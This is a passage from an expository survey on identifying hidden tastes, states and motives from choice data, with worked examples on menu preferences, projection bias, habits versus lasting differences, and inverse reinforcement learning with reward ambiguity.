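where p(s) is the probability she gives to state s. In each state she takes the best item on the menu, and the value of the menu is the average of these best utilities. Suppose Ana thinks that hunger and satiety are equally likely on Friday:

| | Utility if hungry | Utility if sated | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
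| Steak only | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Salad only | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 10 (steak) | 4 (salad) | 7 |

Adding salad to the steak menu is worth 1.5 to her, because half the time it gives her 4 instead of 1.

Two choices are enough to show that Ana has more than one future taste in mind. If she prefers the steak restaurant to the salad restaurant, and the one that serves both to the steak restaurant, no single ranking of the dishes can explain both choices. *Revealed Preference and the Subjective State Space Hypothesis* (Payró, 2019) proves that if a model of this kind fits a finite list of choices between pairs of menus, then one with no more states than choices also fits. So twenty bookings cannot prove that Ana has more than twenty possible tastes.

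It is harder to show that someone does not value flexibility. If Ana books the steak restaurant when she could have kept both dishes as options for the same price, she may expect never to want the salad. As Payró points out, she could still value flexibility between other dishes.

### Which tastes does she have in mind?

Kreps's model has a serious identification problem, which Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate with someone who only cares how many items a menu has. Suppose Ana ranks menus of steak, salad and soup this way. Here are two sets of equally likely states that explain her ranking:

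| Explanation | State | Steak | Salad | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite, the rest tied | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No ties | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If we add up the best utility in each state, any two dishes give 5 and all three give 6 under both explanations. A single dish gives 4 under the first and 3 under the second. Both explanations therefore rank menus only by the number of dishes, with more being better. But they have no ranking of individual dishes in common, so her choices between menus tell us almost nothing about the tastes she expects.

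Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by adding lotteries to the menu. Suppose a menu offers steak for certain or a coin toss between salad and soup, and the analyst adds a coin toss between steak and salad. Under the first explanation, the new option is never better than what she already has, and the total stays at 5. Under the second, it is the best option in state 5, where she likes salad most and soup least, and the total rises from 4.5 to 5. She would therefore pay for the addition only under the second explanation, which lets the analyst tell the two apart. Dekel and colleagues admit that lotteries over food are artificial, but note that any dish is something of a gamble on its spices, temperature and texture.

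They prove that, in general, if Ana will rank lotteries by expected utility in every state, her choices between menus of lotteries identify the full set of rankings she has in mind. The proof relies on the straight indifference lines that expected utility implies. To test for one ranking, the analyst builds a menu whose edges lie along indifference lines, one for each ranking under consideration. Moving one edge outwards adds lotteries that improve the menu only under that edge's ranking. If such additions never matter to Ana, she does not have that ranking in mind.

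The theorem requires only that her ranking of menus be complete, transitive and continuous, and that she not care whether she may toss a coin to decide between the items on a menu.

Dekel and colleagues call the possible later rankings *subjective states*. These are less specific than internal states, because being tired and being sated count as one subjective state if they lead to the same ranking. So the analyst learns that Ana thinks she may rank salad above steak, but not whether the cause would be satiety, a hot evening or a bad conscience.

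The theorem also covers people who want fewer options. A dieter may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve steak because she expects she would order it if she could, and wishes she wouldn't. In the version of the model that adds up utilities across states, the state in which she would order steak has a negative weight. Her choices show which states make her want flexibility and which make her want to commit herself.

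### What choices between menus leave open

The probabilities remain unidentified, as with Ana's bets on her health, because other probabilities, with utilities rescaled to match, give every menu the same value. An analyst who sees her pay for the salad can't tell whether she thinks she is likely to want it or thinks she will want it badly.

Dekel and colleagues suggest that money could help, if its value to her does not depend on the state. They only sketch the idea, but it is easy to follow in our example. Suppose a dollar is always worth one unit of utility to Ana, and the restaurant adds a surcharge of m dollars for the salad. She will order it only when sated, and only if m is less than 3. In advance, having salad on the menu is therefore worth

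0.5 · (3 − m) dollars, or nothing if m is 3 or more.

She stops paying for the option when the surcharge reaches 3 dollars, which shows that salad is worth 3 dollars more than steak to her when she is sated. Each extra dollar of surcharge up to that point lowers the value of the option by 50 cents, which shows that she thinks she has a one-half chance of being sated.

Other methods use different additional evidence. Sadowski's *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) uses observable conditions that affect how likely each taste is, but not the tastes themselves. For example, a late lunch meeting on Friday might change how likely Ana is to be hungry. Her probabilities must add up to one both with and without the meeting, so the analyst can rule out rescaled versions, as in the example of her precautions. *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty* (Karni and Safra, 2016) adapts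 Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical comparisons to moods, such as comparing Beethoven's Ninth Symphony in a good mood with Mozart's Requiem when depressed.

### Waiting to see what she orders

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine a person's choices between menus with what they later pick from them. They represent the later choices with a random utility model, in which each ranking of the options occurs with a fixed probability.

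Suppose Ana goes to the restaurant that serves both dishes every Friday and orders steak half the time. If she ranks steak first only when hungry, the probability that she is hungry is 0.5. Her orders don't show how much she cares about either dish. Her bookings show how much each state contributes to the value of a menu, but not how likely that state is. Dividing each contribution by the observed probability of the state gives the difference in utility between the dishes in that state. Steak is better by 8 when she is hungry, and salad is better by 3 when she is sated.

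This lets the analyst answer questions that neither kind of data can answer alone. If the restaurant has to drop a dish, losing steak would make her worse off by 4 on average, and losing salad by only 1.5. Her orders alone suggest that it doesn't matter which dish is dropped, because she picks each equally often. But as with bets, the analyst still cannot tell whether she is better off hungry or sated.

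The method requires the two kinds of data to fit together in two ways:

- If adding a dish makes a menu strictly better in advance, she must sometimes order that dish.
- If she sometimes orders a dish, and not just to break a tie, then adding it must make the menu strictly better in advance.

The first condition fails if Ana pays for options she never uses. She may value having a choice for its own sake, or expect a taste that never develops. A failure of the second condition suggests that she did not foresee one of her states. For example, suppose she is hungry on 40 per cent of Fridays, sated on 40 per cent and queasy on the rest. She orders soup when queasy, but has never been willing to pay extra for a menu with soup on it. Ahn and Sarver's model then represents her as having planned for hunger and satiety, with equal probabilities, and overlooked queasiness. The analyst knows how often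 she is queasy, but not how much soup matters to her then, because none of her bookings took queasiness into account.

Ahn and Sarver point out a practical difficulty. After one or two queasy evenings, Ana will probably start to value soup on the menu, so her bookings may change while the analyst is collecting them.

A more basic limitation is that the two conditions test only which tastes Ana foresees, not whether she judges their probabilities correctly. Suppose she is hungry on half of Fridays but thinks she is hungry on only a fifth. The analyst will use the observed probability and attribute the effect of her mistake to her utilities. In our example, steak is better by 8 when she is hungry and salad is better by 3 when she is sated, but the analyst would conclude that these differences are 3.2 and 4.8. The analyst would therefore be wrong about which state matters more to her, and could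 not detect the error from the data.

### When the present colours the forecast

Ana can also misjudge how much her tastes will change. Loewenstein and colleagues call this *projection bias*. People understand in which direction their tastes will change, but predict too small a change. If s′ is the person's present state, her prediction of her utility from c in state s is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′).

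The number α ranges from 0, where she predicts her future tastes correctly, to 1, where she expects them to stay as they are now.

Suppose Ana is hungry when she books and α is one half. She correctly predicts her tastes if she is hungry on Friday. If she is sated on Friday, she predicts a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 from steak and 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 from salad. She therefore expects to prefer steak either way, and the steak menu and the full menu are both worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 7.75 to her, so the analyst sees no wish for flexibility. If she is sated when she books, she predicts 5.5 for steak and 3 for salad if she is hungry on Friday, and 1 and 4 if she is sated. The full menu is then worth 4.75 to her, more than salad alone (3.5) or steak alone (3.25).

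| State when booking | Steak only | Salad only | Both | Would she pay for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection bias | 5.5 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Hungry, α = ½ | 7.75 | 2.5 | 7.75 | No |
| Sated, α = ½ | 3.25 | 3.5 | 4.75 | Yes |

If she books when hungry and then orders salad on half of her Fridays, Ahn and Sarver's second condition fails. Under their model, the analyst would wrongly conclude that she overlooked the possibility of being sated. She knew she might be sated but underestimated how much it would change her taste.

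A weaker bias is harder to detect. With α = 0.2, a hungry Ana expects steak to give her 2.8 and salad 3.6 if she is sated. She will still pay for the salad, so both conditions hold and combining the two kinds of data gives a unique answer. That answer is wrong, because the analyst will infer that salad is better by 0.8 when it is actually better by 3.

Loewenstein and colleagues intend their formula as a simplification. It assumes that a person is equally bad at predicting the effects of, for example, thirst and cocaine addiction, which they think is too restrictive as a general rule. They also mention noise as a possible exception to the claim that people foresee the direction of change, because people seem to expect to get used to noise but tend to become more irritated by it.

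### Snacks for next week

If people predicted their tastes correctly, their hunger when ordering a snack for next week would not affect their order, unless it told them something about how hungry they would be next week. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested this in the experiment with office workers mentioned at the beginning. Besides the two groups whose hunger would be the same at both times, they asked hungry workers to order a snack for just after lunch, and sated workers to order one for late in the afternoon. Loewenstein and colleagues report the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

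| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when sated |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Sated when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Both groups ordered more unhealthy snacks for the hungry hour, so the workers clearly anticipated some change in their tastes. But present hunger also raised the share of unhealthy choices by 22 percentage points for snacks arriving at the hungry hour and by 16 points for those arriving after lunch. If the 78 and 26 per cent reflect what people really want in each state, hungry workers anticipated about 70 per cent of the difference between the two states and sated workers about 60 per cent. These figures do not directly estimate α, which is a weight on utilities rather than on shares of choices.

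Other explanations are possible. The study used the time of day to vary hunger, so tiredness at the end of the afternoon could also have affected the orders. Hunger may also have made people care less about the future. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment in which people who had fasted for ten hours faced choices such as five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours. It reports that hunger affected decisions about both food and other goods. Read and van Leeuwen's participants would get either snack a week later, so impatience to eat can't explain the result. But the harm from an unhealthy snack comes after the pleasure, and someone who cares less about later harm might order chocolate even if she predicts her tastes perfectly.

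An experiment with coffee mugs, which Loewenstein and colleagues also describe, avoids the problem of health. People tend to value a mug more once they own it, so ownership acts like a state that changes their tastes. Owners asked for $6.37 on average to give up their mug, while non-owners offered $1.85. The researchers then paid both groups for accurate guesses about each other. Owners guessed that non-owners would offer $3.93, and non-owners guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Both groups knew the direction of the difference but underestimated its size. A second study found a similar error when people predicted their own behaviour. They asked for significantly more when they actually received a mug than they had said they would.

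Evidence on illness is harder to interpret. In one study, healthy people predicted a quality of life of 0.39 on dialysis, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while patients reported 0.56. A real difference would matter a great deal for advance choices about treatment. Patients may use the scale differently from healthy people, although Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which a more precise scale made the gap larger.

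### Coats, convertibles and cinema tickets

These studies rely on small decisions in experiments or on answers to questions. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for the same bias in catalogue orders for cold-weather items. A buyer who orders a coat on an unusually cold day may overestimate how much she will want it on ordinary days, and then send it back. They estimated that the probability of a return was 3.95 per cent higher when the temperature on the order day was 30°F lower.

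Returns are better evidence than sales here. People might buy more coats on cold days because the cold reminds them that they need one, but a useful reminder should not make them more likely to send the coat back. The effect is small for such a large drop in temperature, though buyers may keep things they regret because returning them is a nuisance. Cold weather might also attract customers who buy on impulse and return more of everything.

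*Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* examines much more expensive decisions, using data on more than forty million vehicle purchases and four million house purchases. The weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. Buyers also valued a swimming pool or central air conditioning more highly when they bought a house in summer. People keep cars and houses through all seasons, so one warm week should make little difference to what they are worth. But a convertible bought on a sunny day gives some pleasure that same afternoon, and someone who already wants one may wait for good weather to try it out. The large number of purchases makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out these two.

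Buchheim and Kolaska chose a setting where buyers get no immediate enjoyment, the advance sale of online tickets for an outdoor cinema. Each ticket is for a specific date, so sunshine on the day of the order doesn't make the film more enjoyable. They discuss two further reasons present conditions might affect such orders. Buyers may expect the current weather to last, or present conditions may draw their attention to some features of a choice and away from others.

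### Telling the mistakes apart

In our notation, extrapolation is an error in p(s) and projection bias is an error in u(x,s). An analyst who sees only choices between menus of dishes learns about the product p(s)u(x,s), so either error could explain why a hungry Ana would pay less than she should for the salad.

The salad surcharge could distinguish them if a dollar is worth the same to her in every state. Without any bias, the option to have salad at a surcharge of m dollars is worth 0.5 · (3 − m) dollars to her in advance. If hunger makes her think that satiety has a probability of only 0.2, the value becomes 0.2 · (3 − m). She then pays less for the option, but still gives it up only when the surcharge reaches 3 dollars. If she instead projects her hunger with α = 0.2, the value becomes 0.5 · (0.8 − m), and she gives up the option at 80 cents.

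The analyst could also have her book in both states. Under the projection bias formula, people predict their tastes correctly for the state they are already in. Ana's bookings when sated would therefore show how much better salad is than steak when she is sated, and her bookings when hungry would show how much better steak is when she is hungry. With α = 0.2, the correct differences are 3 and 8, while a hungry Ana predicts a difference of only 0.8 in favour of salad if she is sated. The formula implies that

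0.8 = 3 − α · (3 + 8),

which gives α = 0.2. The analyst can then correct bookings that Ana made in one state for her prediction of the other. This requires a record of her hunger on the day she booked, as well as on the day she ate.

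## Can choice data tell a changing state from lasting differences and habits?

If half of a restaurant's orders are for steak and half are for salad, every diner may be ordering steak when hungry and salad when not. Or half the diners may always want steak and the other half always want salad. If the restaurant doesn't record who placed each order, its sales fit both explanations equally well.

Following the same diners across visits helps. Suppose each diner comes twice, and her hunger on one visit is unrelated to her hunger on the other. If everyone is like Ana, about half the diners switch dishes between visits, whereas nobody switches if there are two fixed types. Real diners often fall somewhere in between, and then a third possibility is that eating steak last time changes how much a diner wants it this time.

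### Different tastes, same frequencies

Both kinds of variation fit a random utility model, like the one Ahn and Sarver used for Ana's restaurant orders. If each ranking has a fixed probability, the share of choices that go to x on menu A is

P(x | A) = the total probability of all rankings that put x first among the items in A.

*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) notes that we can read these probabilities as proportions of a population or as how often one person is in each condition.

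With three fruits, choice frequencies determine the probability of every ranking. For example, the share of people who rank the apple first, the banana second and the orange last equals the share who choose a banana over an orange minus the share who choose a banana when an apple is also available. If this difference is negative, no random utility model fits.

With four fruits this no longer works. Let a, b, c and d be an apple, a banana, cherries and dates, and write each ranking as a string with the best fruit first. Compare two populations:

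- Half rank the fruits abcd and half badc.
- Half rank them abdc and half bacd.

In both populations, when a menu has both an apple and a banana, half the people take the apple and half take the banana. If only one of these two is on the menu, everyone takes it. If neither is, half take cherries and half take dates. The populations therefore have the same choice frequencies on every menu, but people who prefer apples to bananas prefer cherries to dates in the first population and dates to cherries in the second.

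We can tell the two populations apart if we observe two choices by each person. Suppose we ask everyone to choose between an apple and a banana, and also between cherries and dates. People in the first population pick either the apple and cherries or the banana and dates, while people in the second pick either the apple and dates or the banana and cherries.

If the rankings belong to one person in different states, she has to make both choices in the same state. If her state changes randomly between them, all four combinations are equally common in both cases. Eating the apple might change her state, so it is safer if she makes both choices before eating anything.

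A single choice between lotteries can also reveal two preferences at once. Suppose the menu has four coin tosses: apple or cherries, apple or dates, banana or cherries, and banana or dates. Someone who ranks lotteries by expected utility will choose the toss that combines her favourite of apple and banana with her favourite of cherries and dates, so her choice reveals both preferences. In general, choice frequencies over lotteries identify a unique distribution of preferences if everyone maximises expected utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) shows that this remains true for a model of people who dislike disappointment, but can fail for weighted expected utility, a closely related theory. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020), which studies lotteries over three prizes, finds that joint choices from a few menus are enough to identify the distribution if the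 analyst suitably restricts the possible preferences.

### Habits and lasting differences

People who have done something before are often more likely to do it again. In 1981 the economist James Heckman distinguished two reasons for this. In *true state dependence*, the earlier choice changes the person's present preferences or opportunities. In *spurious state dependence*, a lasting difference between her and other people explains both choices, and the earlier one has no effect on the later one.

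"State" here means what the person did before. Turansick (2025), in *Consumption Dependent Random Utility*, calls the effect of past choices *consumption dependence* and reserves "state dependence" for the influence of outside conditions such as the weather. Hunger can fall into either category. If Ana is hungry because she ordered only a salad at lunch, her earlier choice has changed her present preferences, but not if she is hungry because of a long walk. The effect of a past choice can also be negative, as when a diner who has just eaten lamb no longer wants any.

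Suppose 120 shoppers each buy either coffee or tea once a week for three weeks. Of the 60 who start with coffee, 30 buy it all three times, and 10 follow each of the other three sequences. The 60 who start with tea are the mirror image. Here are two explanations:

- **Lasting differences.** Half the shoppers buy coffee with a probability of about 0.79 every week, and the other half with a probability of about 0.21. Nothing they buy affects these probabilities.
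- **Habit.** All the shoppers are alike. After n purchases, of which k were coffee, a shopper buys coffee with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is one half at the start, two thirds after one coffee and three quarters after two.

Under the habit rule, 60 shoppers buy coffee in the first week, 40 of them buy it again in the second, and 30 of those buy it in the third. The two fixed types produce the same numbers when rounded to whole shoppers.

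A longer record does not solve the problem if there can be more than two types. The habit rule, known in statistics as Pólya's urn, gives every sequence of purchases, of any length, exactly the same probability as a population in which each person has a fixed probability of buying coffee and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A slowly changing state leaves a different pattern. Suppose each shopper is in the mood for either coffee or tea, and has a two-thirds chance of being in the same mood the following week. Among the 60 who start with coffee, we would now expect:

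| Purchases | Lasting differences, or a habit that counts all past purchases | Changing mood, or a habit that depends only on the last purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, coffee, coffee | 30 | 27 |
| Coffee, coffee, tea | 10 | 13 |
| Coffee, tea, coffee | 10 | 7 |
| Coffee, tea, tea | 10 | 13 |

With fixed probabilities, "coffee, coffee, tea" is as common as "coffee, tea, coffee", because both contain two coffees and one tea. With a changing mood, the first is more common because it has only one switch. But a habit can also produce this pattern, if shoppers have a two-thirds chance of repeating their last purchase regardless of earlier ones. The order of purchases can be evidence against fixed probabilities, but it cannot show whether one purchase causes the next.

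### A week without tea

To find out whether purchases affect later purchases, we need something unrelated to people's tastes to change what they buy. Suppose the shop has no tea in the first week, so all 120 shoppers buy coffee. The tea is back in the second week.

| Explanation | Coffee buyers in the second week | Does the order of purchases matter in normal weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences | 60 | No |
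| Habit that counts all past purchases | 80 | No |
| Changing mood | 60 | Yes |
| Habit that depends only on the last purchase | 80 | Yes |

If purchases reflect tastes without changing them, half the shoppers return to tea after a week of forced coffee. If purchases form habits, some of the tea drinkers stay with coffee. In this example, data from the shortage and the normal weeks together distinguish all four explanations.

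The shortage test can't separate habit from learning. A shopper who had never tried coffee may discover that she likes it, in which case she has gained information rather than a habit. Turansick's model treats both as consumption dependence.

The shortage must also be unrelated to who is shopping. If the shop stopped stocking tea because its customers had lost interest in it, coffee would remain popular afterwards even if no one had formed a habit. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) points out that most work on random choice assumes the menus people face are unrelated to their preferences. If 90 per cent of diners take steak from a menu of steak, salad and soup, then at least 90 per cent of those diners prefer steak to salad. We can extend this to the wider population only if the diners are typical of it, and people who choose to eat at a steakhouse probably aren't.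 The paper derives bounds on the distribution of preferences without this assumption, using data on how often people face each menu and what they choose from it.

### What did she turn down?

Turansick generalises the comparison between normal and restricted weeks. In his model, each person chooses twice. Her second ranking may depend on her first choice, which captures habits, and on her first ranking, which captures everything else that connects the two occasions. The analyst needs to know how often each *pair* of choices occurs, for many combinations of first and second menus. The full theory uses every combination, but Turansick also develops a test for data that lack some of them.

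Two comparisons are especially useful:

- If the first menu affects the overall shares on the second occasion, past choices matter. In the tea shortage, this is the difference between 60 and 80 coffee buyers.
- If people made the same first choice from different menus and later behave differently, habit cannot be the whole explanation.

An example adapted from Turansick illustrates the second comparison. Half the shoppers rank coffee first, tea second and water third, the other half rank them the opposite way, and their tastes never change. If the first menu offers coffee and tea, the people who take tea are those who like coffee least, and next week they will choose tea over coffee. If it offers tea and water, the people who take tea are those who like coffee most, and next week they will choose coffee over tea. Pure habit cannot explain why the two groups of tea drinkers later choose differently,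 because both drank the same tea. The difference comes from their fixed tastes, which can be inferred from the drink they turned down.

Turansick proves that habit alone can explain the choices exactly when they meet this requirement and two general conditions of his model. Habits and other differences can also operate together. Suppose two thirds of shoppers who freely choose coffee buy it again, but only 70 of the 120 buy it after the tea shortage. Since 70 is more than 60, the forced purchase had some effect. But 70 is only 58 per cent of the 120, which is less than two thirds, so the shoppers who freely chose coffee must have differed from the rest.

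Turansick's model excludes one kind of internal state that may matter in practice, self-control that wears down as people resist temptation. He describes people who can resist cake the first time they see it but not the second. If they turn down cake on Monday, they are more likely to take it on Tuesday than if there had been no cake on Monday, even though they eat the same thing on Monday in both cases. The model rules this out because the first menu can affect later preferences only through what people choose from it.

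### Do they look ahead?

Someone who knows that today's choice will change her future preferences may consider this when choosing. Turansick compares such people with *myopic* ones, who choose whatever they like best at the moment. Suppose Ana will eat out today and tomorrow, and wants steak once and fish once, preferably steak first. If both restaurants serve both dishes, she has steak today. If she learns that tomorrow's restaurant serves only steak, she has fish today. A myopic diner would ignore tomorrow's menu.

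Turansick proves that if today's choices do not depend on tomorrow's menu, any data consistent with forward-looking people are also consistent with myopic people whose preferences may depend on their past choices. Only evidence of such dependence can separate the two in his setting, so the analyst needs data in which people know tomorrow's menu when they choose today, and in which that menu varies. Many datasets record only how often people make each first choice and how often each second choice follows it. Turansick points out that using this format means assuming that the first choice doesn't depend on the second menu, so these datasets leave out the evidence the analyst needs.

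In *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Schiraldi and Levy (2020) use longer sequences of choices to measure how much people care about the future. They assume that a person counts utility one period ahead δ times as much as utility now. In standard models of repeated choice, the analyst can't infer δ without further assumptions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the analyst can infer δ when past choices affect later menus or preferences, but only if this influence lasts at least two periods.

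For example, suppose a café offers cake to anyone who bought coffee on their previous visit. A customer who gets 3 units of utility from coffee and 1 more from the prospect of cake next time makes the same choices as one who gets 4 from coffee and never thinks ahead.

Now suppose the café offers cake only to people who bought coffee on both of their previous two visits. Buying coffee today then gets her cake next time only if she also bought coffee last time. If she ignores the future, her last purchase makes no difference to how much she wants coffee today. If having bought coffee last time makes today's coffee worth 1 unit more to her, and her other choices show that cake is worth 2, then δ is one half.

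The analyst has to assume more when people form habits. Last week's coffee may change both how much a person enjoys today's coffee and what she expects from next week's. Schiraldi and Levy therefore assume that the utility of at least one alternative does not depend on certain differences in past choices, and that the analyst knows how much the utility of one alternative differs between two histories of choices. They need further restrictions to identify the whole utility function.

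If past choices affect only the menus, and the unobserved influences on choice have the same known distribution in every state, the method can recover utilities in different states on a common scale, up to one constant. We could then compare how much a person values a sandwich when hungry and when full. But if hungry people choose more erratically, the second assumption fails and the comparison will be wrong.

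The analyst must observe each person's choices over time, along with the menus and the relevant states. If people also belong to hidden types with different preferences, Schiraldi and Levy's result for history-dependent menus requires at least three alternatives and nine periods, and the analyst must know how many types there are. They also assume that any other unobserved influences are independent from one period to the next. A mood that lasts for several weeks would violate this assumption unless the analyst can measure it.

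### Types that share a changing state

Kops and colleagues model choices that depend on a person's lasting type and a changing state, neither of which the analyst observes. Each type has a fixed choice in each state, and the states occur with the same probabilities for every type. The analyst sees only each alternative's overall share of choices from a single menu.

Suppose one type of diner orders soup on cold days and salad on warm days, while another always orders salad. Over many days, 30 per cent of orders are for soup. If half the days are cold, the first type must make up 60 per cent of the diners. If three quarters are cold, it makes up 40 per cent. The analyst therefore needs to know how often each state occurs and what each type chooses in it to find the mix of types from choices on a single menu.

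Kops and colleagues show that the shares of two types can be identified only if the types choose differently in at least one state, and even this is not always enough. Suppose the first type orders soup on cold days and salad on warm ones, and the second does the reverse. If half the days are cold, half of all orders will be for soup, whatever the mix of types. But if three quarters of the days are cold and 60 per cent of orders are for soup, the first type makes up 70 per cent of the diners. Kops and colleagues call identification *generic* when it fails only at exceptional values, such as an even split between cold and warm days. With three types, three dishes and two states, generic identification requires every pair of types to differ in some state and every dish to be chosen by some type in some state. With four types and four dishes, these two conditions are no longer sufficient.

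An analyst who observes three choices by each person may be able to identify both the mix of types and how often each type chooses each alternative. She no longer needs to know the state probabilities in advance, but the types must differ enough in what they might choose. Two choices are not enough. In the first two weeks of the coffee example, 40 shoppers buy coffee twice, 40 buy tea twice and 40 switch. Two equally common types who buy coffee with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21 would produce this pattern, but so would a population in which a quarter of shoppers always buy coffee and the rest buy it a third of the time. The analyst can tell them apart in the third week, because 30 people in the first population would have bought coffee all three times, compared with about 33 in the second.

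This method assumes that a person's choices are independent of each other once we know her type, which rules out habits and moods that last from one choice to the next. If the analyst applies it to 120 identical shoppers whose habits depend on all their past purchases, she will find two types of shopper who don't exist, one that buys coffee 79 per cent of the time and one that buys it 21 per cent of the time. A fourth week of data would hardly help her detect the mistake, since 24 of the shoppers would buy coffee every week, compared with about 23 if the two types were real. The mistake would be much clearer if tea were unavailable in the first week, because 80 shoppers would then buy coffee in the second week, compared with 60 if the two types were real.

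## Can an observer recover hidden motives from a sequence of actions?

The coffee and tea shoppers made one purchase a week, and each purchase was an end in itself. Animals, however, often act to get something later. A mouse that turns left in a maze may be trying to reach water, and probably has no preference for left turns themselves. To infer what the mouse wants, an observer has to consider where its actions lead.

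Computer scientists call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer tries to infer from an agent's actions what rewards it was pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and works out the actions.

### From actions to rewards

The analyst first lists the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take in each, and the situation that follows each action. Computer scientists call these situations "states", though these states usually describe the agent's surroundings rather than its internal state. The unknown is the *reward function* R, which gives a number to every step the agent might take. As in the homeostatic model, a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

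Suppose a mouse lives in three places in a row: its home, a corridor and a water port. Reaching the port gives it a reward of 8 and ends the trip, no other step has any reward, and γ is one half. In the corridor, running to the port is worth 8. At home, running to the corridor is worth 0 + ½ × 8 = 4, because the water is then one step away. Staying at home for a step and running afterwards is worth ½ × 4 = 2. In general, the value of an action a in situation s is

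Q(s, a) = immediate reward + γ × the value of acting as well as possible afterwards.

A perfect agent always takes the action with the highest value. Most methods allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent is *noisily rational*, which usually means that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Under this assumption, the mouse at home would run about seven times as often as it stayed, since the values differ by 2 and e² is about 7.4. The analyst searches for the reward function that makes the recorded actions optimal or, if the model allows mistakes, as probable as possible.

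Recovering hidden motives from actions is close to what economists do with shopping records. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses Afriat's theorem to infer a radar's goal from how it responds to a drone. Like Afriat's theorem, classical inverse reinforcement learning gives a list of linear inequalities. They come from the requirement that no other action would have been better, and the rewards are the unknowns. Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate is not useful, because utility is only ordinal here, and that analysts should report the whole set of utility functions that fit.

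### Why unlimited data leave many rewards

Here are two reward functions for the mouse:

| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Home to corridor | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in corridor | 0 | −2 |
| Corridor to home | 0 | −4 |
| Corridor to port | 8 | 4 |

Under A, the mouse cares only about water. Under B, it also enjoys entering the corridor and hates going back. Both predict exactly the same behaviour, including how often the mouse makes each mistake, because the rewards and penalties that B adds cancel out. B adds a reward of 2 for entering the corridor and a penalty of 4 for leaving it. If the mouse leaves at once, the penalty comes one step after the reward, so it counts half and cancels the reward exactly. Staying for a step counts as leaving and re-entering, so it adds −4 + 2 = −2, and the discounted total is still zero.

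This is an example of *potential shaping*. The analyst can assign each situation s any number Φ(s), as long as it is zero where the trip ends, and add γ · Φ(next situation) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. In the table, Φ is 4 for the corridor and 0 elsewhere.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. If the agent is noisily rational and the analyst knows how noisy, the only sources of ambiguity are potential shaping and chance outcomes. When a door leads at random to one of two rooms, choices about the door depend only on the average reward for going through it, so raising the reward for entering one room and lowering it for the other doesn't change behaviour if the average stays the same. A perfectly rational agent reveals even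 less, because it never makes the mistakes that would show how much better one action is than another. Any rewards that make the same actions best would explain its behaviour equally well.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity may be harmless. An analyst who wants only to predict the mouse's path through the same maze can use A or B, but can't learn from that path whether the mouse likes corridors. Watching the agent in several environments can help. Skalse and colleagues also prove that noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour would, in the limit, reveal the reward of every possible step. A researcher could ask a person to make such comparisons, but couldn't ask a mouse.

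### Letting the motive switch

So far we have assumed that the mouse has one reward function. But if it seeks water when thirsty and goes home when it isn't, fitting a single reward function to the whole record will mix the two motives together. The obvious remedy is to fit a separate reward function for each motive and treat the motive at each step as a hidden variable.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, estimate the motives and their rewards together. If the analyst knew which motive was active at each step, she could fit each reward function to its own steps. If she knew the reward functions, she could tell which motive best explained each step. She knows neither, so she starts with a guess and alternates:

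1. Work out how often an agent with each motive would take each action.
2. Use this to estimate the probability that each motive was active at each step.
3. Refit each motive's reward function, counting each step in proportion to that probability.
4. Refit the probabilities of switching between motives, and return to the first step until the fit stops improving.

Statisticians call this procedure *expectation-maximisation*. Suppose a mouse at a fork turns towards the port. A mouse seeking water would turn that way 90 per cent of the time and a mouse going home 30 per cent of the time. If the two motives were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it was seeking water is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75 per cent. The turn therefore counts as three quarters of an observation for the water motive and one quarter for the home motive.

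If the mouse has a 10 per cent chance of switching motives between steps, the probability that it is still seeking water at the next fork is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent. A second turn towards the port raises this to 88 per cent. Because motives tend to last, the second turn also raises the probability that the mouse was seeking water at the first turn, from 75 to 88 per cent.

The analyst chooses how many motives the procedure produces, and different starting guesses can lead to different answers. The procedure labels its maps of rewards "1" and "2", and the researchers decide which one to call thirst. The rewards also remain ambiguous, because the equations that Zhu and colleagues solve fix them at each place only up to a constant. The algorithm therefore has to pick one solution by convention.

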